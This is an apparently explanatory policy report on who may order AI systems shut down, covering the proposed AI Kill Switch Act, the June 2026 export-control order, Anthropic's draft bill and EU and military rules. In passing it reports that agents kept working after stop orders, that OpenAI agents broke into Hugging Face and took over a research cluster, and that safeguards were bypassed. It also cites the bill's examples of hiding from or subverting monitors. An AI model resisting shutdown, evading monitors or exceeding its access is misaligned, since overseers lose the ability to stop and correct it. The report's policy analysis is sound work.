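AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, observes that states tend not to request special inspections of a country that a great power protects. It proposes that unusual patterns in computing should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

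The United States and China have so far discussed a much simpler measure, a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it on 20 September 2026, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). By the next day, China had not said whether it would accept. A country could use such a system to report that it had stopped its agents, but the other country would still need a way to check.

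## Who may order a shutdown, and under what rules?

The United States has no federal law written for shutting down an AI system. The government had to "awkwardly use an export law" to cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). On 23 July, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a specific power to shut down AI systems.

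### Whom the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the bill would apply to a company that meets all of these conditions:

- It runs an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, or it runs a product containing such a system.
- It offers the system to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar.
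- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The bill would not cover the shop chain, because it only uses agents, but would probably cover the provider of the agents' model. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would update the definitions within 90 days of enactment and yearly after that.

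A covered company would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The sponsors' press release also lists throttling, but the bill only requires the Secretary to consider mandating it, along with other graduated measures such as moving customers to a backup or an earlier version.

All of these controls act on the model or on access to it, so an order to the provider would leave the purchasing agents' supplier logins and queued jobs in place.

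### What would count as an incident

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
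- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include subverting a monitor and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

The $100 million threshold for damage is high. If the purchasing fleet's 4,000 agents placed 48,000 orders an hour and each order wasted $500, they would cause $24 million in damage an hour and take more than four hours to reach the threshold.

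The loss-of-control definition has no such threshold. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, some agents carried on with their tasks after a stop order. If a commercial agent did the same, a strict reader might call that an unintended goal, even if the agent only finished tidying a spreadsheet. The company would then have to report it to the Secretary within 15 days of learning of it. One stop order to a large fleet could produce hundreds of such cases.

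### From the order to the appeal

Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. After receiving the order, the company would also have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (automatic records of what the system did), tell operators and users how the order might affect them, and confirm that it had complied, all as soon as practicable.

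Preserving the weights keeps evidence for investigators and also allows the model to be restarted. An order under this bill would therefore be a stand-down unless officials never allowed a restart. The duty to notify users applies only "to the extent practicable" and sets no minimum warning period, so the head of purchasing might learn of an order only when her agents stopped.

The Secretary would have to check the company's confirmation through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. The bill sets no deadline for this check, and a quick check could miss something, as OpenAI's staff missed a checkpoint in July.

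A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. If the June order had been issued under this bill, Anthropic would have had until the evening of Sunday 14 June to ask for reconsideration, and an answer would have been due by 19 June at the latest. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The bill does not say when an order expires.

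Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the bill's general rules and $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions. The Secretary would have to give notice and hold a hearing before imposing a fine, and would consider the company's good faith and whether it had reported its own violation. A trivial violation or technical defect would not count if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it.

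In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, newly elected chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass the bill before its term ends in early January. If it doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Their press release cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed ability to shut systems down. That is a different question from whether the government should be able to order a shutdown.

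### The exception for tests

The bill's emergency power might not have applied to either the June shutdown or July's break-in at Hugging Face, though the sponsors say the bill "addresses the problems" behind both.

By June, researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. No one claimed that the model had pursued its own goal, hidden anything from a monitor or caused $100 million in damage. Officials feared what people might do with it, but the bill requires an incident that has already occurred.

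It is less clear whether the July break-in would count as a covered incident. A covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its faults. OpenAI said the break-in "occurred during an internal evaluation", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A company's lawyers could argue that the whole episode was a test and therefore exempt.

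The government could reasonably reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that Hugging Face's servers were not part of OpenAI's controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the company could rely on that phrase instead.

The bill may also not cover most of the agents. About 95 per cent ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released, and Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems that companies offer to others. On a broader reading, the bill applies to OpenAI because it sells models, and the company's duties then extend to every sufficiently expensive system it runs. Even the narrow reading would cover the remaining agents, which ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

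Evaluators provoke models into deception and sabotage every day, and without an exception for tests, the agency would receive too many reports to handle. But the exception depends on why the agents were running, not on the actions that caused Hugging Face's losses.

### Agents on downloaded models

The bill would do little about agents that run on downloaded weights. A developer that only publishes weights may not be offering a "hosted service, or other similar mechanism". Even if the definition included that developer, the developer could not stop inference on a stranger's machine.

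If the shop chain downloaded a model and ran its purchasing agents on its own servers, it could stop them itself. But the Secretary could not order it to do so under this bill, because the chain would be using the model without supplying it to customers. The bill would cover a cloud company that earned $500 million from hosting the same model. That company could close its own service, but anyone who had downloaded a copy of the model could keep running it.

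When updating the definitions, the Secretary would have to consider how developers make their weights available. A future rule might therefore cover more companies.

### The legal basis of the June order

On 16 June, Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, which made clear which law the department had relied on. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter was an "is informed" notice under the Export Administration Regulations. In such a notice, the department privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation.

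The department has used these notices fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The breadth of the June letter was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users from a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied to foreign nationals everywhere. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

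The order is lawful only if Anthropic was exporting something. Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, considered what that might be.

| Possible export | Whom a control would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who handle them | The weights stay on Anthropic's servers, so ordinary users never receive them |
| Dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack | Foreign users who ask for them | A ban on all access needs proof that Anthropic's filters don't work |
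| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | Export law has not traditionally covered the use of software over the internet |

Rozenshtein found the government's authority plausible but doubted the last theory. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

Harvard Law Review is more sceptical. US law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology itself. Fable 5 users send questions and get answers without seeing the weights or the source code.

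The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused foreign laboratories of doing this. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. That is also possible but laborious, and the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner the running version as this kind of export.

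On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties, including Lieu, sent Lutnick questions about what evidence he had, whether other models could do the same things, and who would decide when access could resume (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The dispute reached a court on 23 June, when the company Legion Legaltech sued the government. In July, the head of the department's export control bureau told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

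### Anthropic's draft bill

Days before the June letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside evaluators found its risks unacceptable. He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, according to Rozenshtein. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices.

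Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The companies they evaluate could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

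*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a proposal under which the government would have to prove its case to a court. This would have made the June order much harder to issue, because a judge would have had to decide between Anthropic's view that the weakness was minor and the administration's view that it was serious.

The two bills would also treat the same emergency differently. If agents took over a water company's pumps but hadn't yet done any damage, this would probably count as a loss-of-control scenario under the AI Kill Switch Act, and the Secretary could order the provider to stop them that day. Under Anthropic's draft, officials would first have to show a court that more than 50 people were in imminent danger, or that the damage would exceed $1 billion. However, the draft would let the government act on a risk before any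 incident had occurred, which the AI Kill Switch Act's emergency power would not allow.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says that Anthropic's draft bill would arguably make it legally harder than it is today to keep a dangerous model from being released. It also calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill on the oversight of advanced AI. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legislative language and did not include everything it wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) was not persuaded, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would accept. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws.

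### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk AI systems and another for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. High-risk systems include ones that screen job applicants or help keep the electricity supply safe. Article 14 requires their makers to let a human overseer bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or similar procedure. If a maker has reason to think its system breaks the rules, Article 20 requires the maker to fix, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately.

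These duties do not apply yet. The July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. They would probably never apply to the purchasing agents, because buying fruit is not on the list.

The rules for providers of general-purpose models took effect earlier, on 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model and ask the provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

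This procedure suits a model that has caused concern for months better than agents that are currently breaking into a company's systems. The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before asking for anything, and it can accept binding commitments instead of a recall.

The EU Act also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Lawyers could argue about whether agents that were supposed to stay in a laboratory but got out were being tested in real-world conditions.

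### Weapons that operators must be able to turn off

The EU Act leaves out systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes. The US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. The department incorporated these principles into Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, when it reissued the directive in January 2023.

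The directive also requires clear procedures for trained operators to turn a weapon's functions on and off. If an autonomous weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop the attack or get an operator's input before continuing. The second rule matters when the radio fails, because an operator can't deactivate a drone that can't receive the command.

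The military therefore lets the people who use a weapon stop it, as a company does when it gives the head of purchasing control of her fleet of agents. The directive doesn't give any outside authority that power, and the department can change the policy without a vote in Congress.

### How much discretion should officials have?

Klaassen and Frazier object that it is unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is fairly clear about who would use one. It is vaguer about when, because much depends on what counts as an unintended goal. The Secretary would both decide whether an incident had occurred and hear the company's first objection. Nonpublic information that the company submitted would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so outsiders might never see the evidence, although Congress would get a report.

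The government already has wide discretion. In June it shut down two models with a letter that gave no reasons. By comparison, a bill that requires a specific incident, a proportionate response and a report to Congress would restrain officials as well as empower them. But it would leave the export power in place, so a future administration could choose whichever law had fewer conditions.

An essay in War on the Rocks proposes a separate agency to review the security of AI systems, with emergency powers and safeguards against industry influence. It responds to the fear that companies would capture such an agency by arguing that they have more influence without one, because officials then have to rely on unchecked claims. That is a good argument for giving the government its own technical staff, but it doesn't show that an agency would remain independent once the same few companies became its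 main source of information.

### Would an order come in time?

On 19 July, OpenAI's agents took over a research cluster within five and a half hours of the decisive alert. The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company 15 days to report an incident, and the Secretary would then have to consult two other officials before acting. In a similar case, the government would probably hear about the agents after the company had either stopped them or failed to do so.

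Anthropic turned off two models within about seven hours of receiving the June letter, so a company can act quickly once it has an order. The delay comes earlier, while officials find out what is happening and decide what to do. Anthropic's draft would add a court case to that stage.

For fast incidents, the duty to maintain a working shutdown capability may matter more than the power to order its use, because a company that has built and tested its controls can act without waiting for a federal order. The bill requires the capability but doesn't explicitly require regular tests, though the detailed rules could add that requirement.

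### Would a company use its switch?

A company that can shut down its agents may still choose not to, and Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned" for it to do so. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, takes the opposite view in the sponsors' press release. He expects developers who can monitor and shut down their agents to win customers from those who can't. Both may be right, because a customer might pay for a provider's ability to stop an agent but still leave if a shutdown interrupts service for a week.

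The bill's fines would affect a company's decision only after a shutdown order. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day. If an order would cost it all of that, paying a $20 million daily fine is cheaper than obeying, though the company would also risk a lawsuit by the Attorney General. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the same fine is nearly 15 times its daily revenue. The EU's maximum fine grows with turnover and would be $1.5 billion for the larger company, equal to 75 days of the American fine.

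Before a shutdown order, the company has an incentive to decide that nothing reportable has happened. The bill's reduced fines for voluntary disclosure are only a weak incentive to report. Hall reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised the idea of mandatory kill switches in September. A mandate would stop rivals from saving money by leaving the switches out, but it would not help a company that had to shut down alone while its rivals kept selling.

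### Orders that stop at a border

A government can order a company within its jurisdiction to cut off customers anywhere, as in the June letter. But it has little power over a foreign company that runs its models abroad, or over a foreign customer who has already downloaded an American model. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Secretary investigate outside the United States only where other laws allow it.

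Conversely, the Commission can have a model taken off the European market, but that would not stop the model from running in Texas. If the purchasing fleet used one provider in California and another in Paris, an order from Washington could stop half the agents while the rest kept buying oranges.

The essay in War on the Rocks suggests that allies should recognise one another's security reviews, which could save officials from repeating an investigation in every country. This would help most where the provider was willing to obey, and much less against a state that wants its own agents to keep running.
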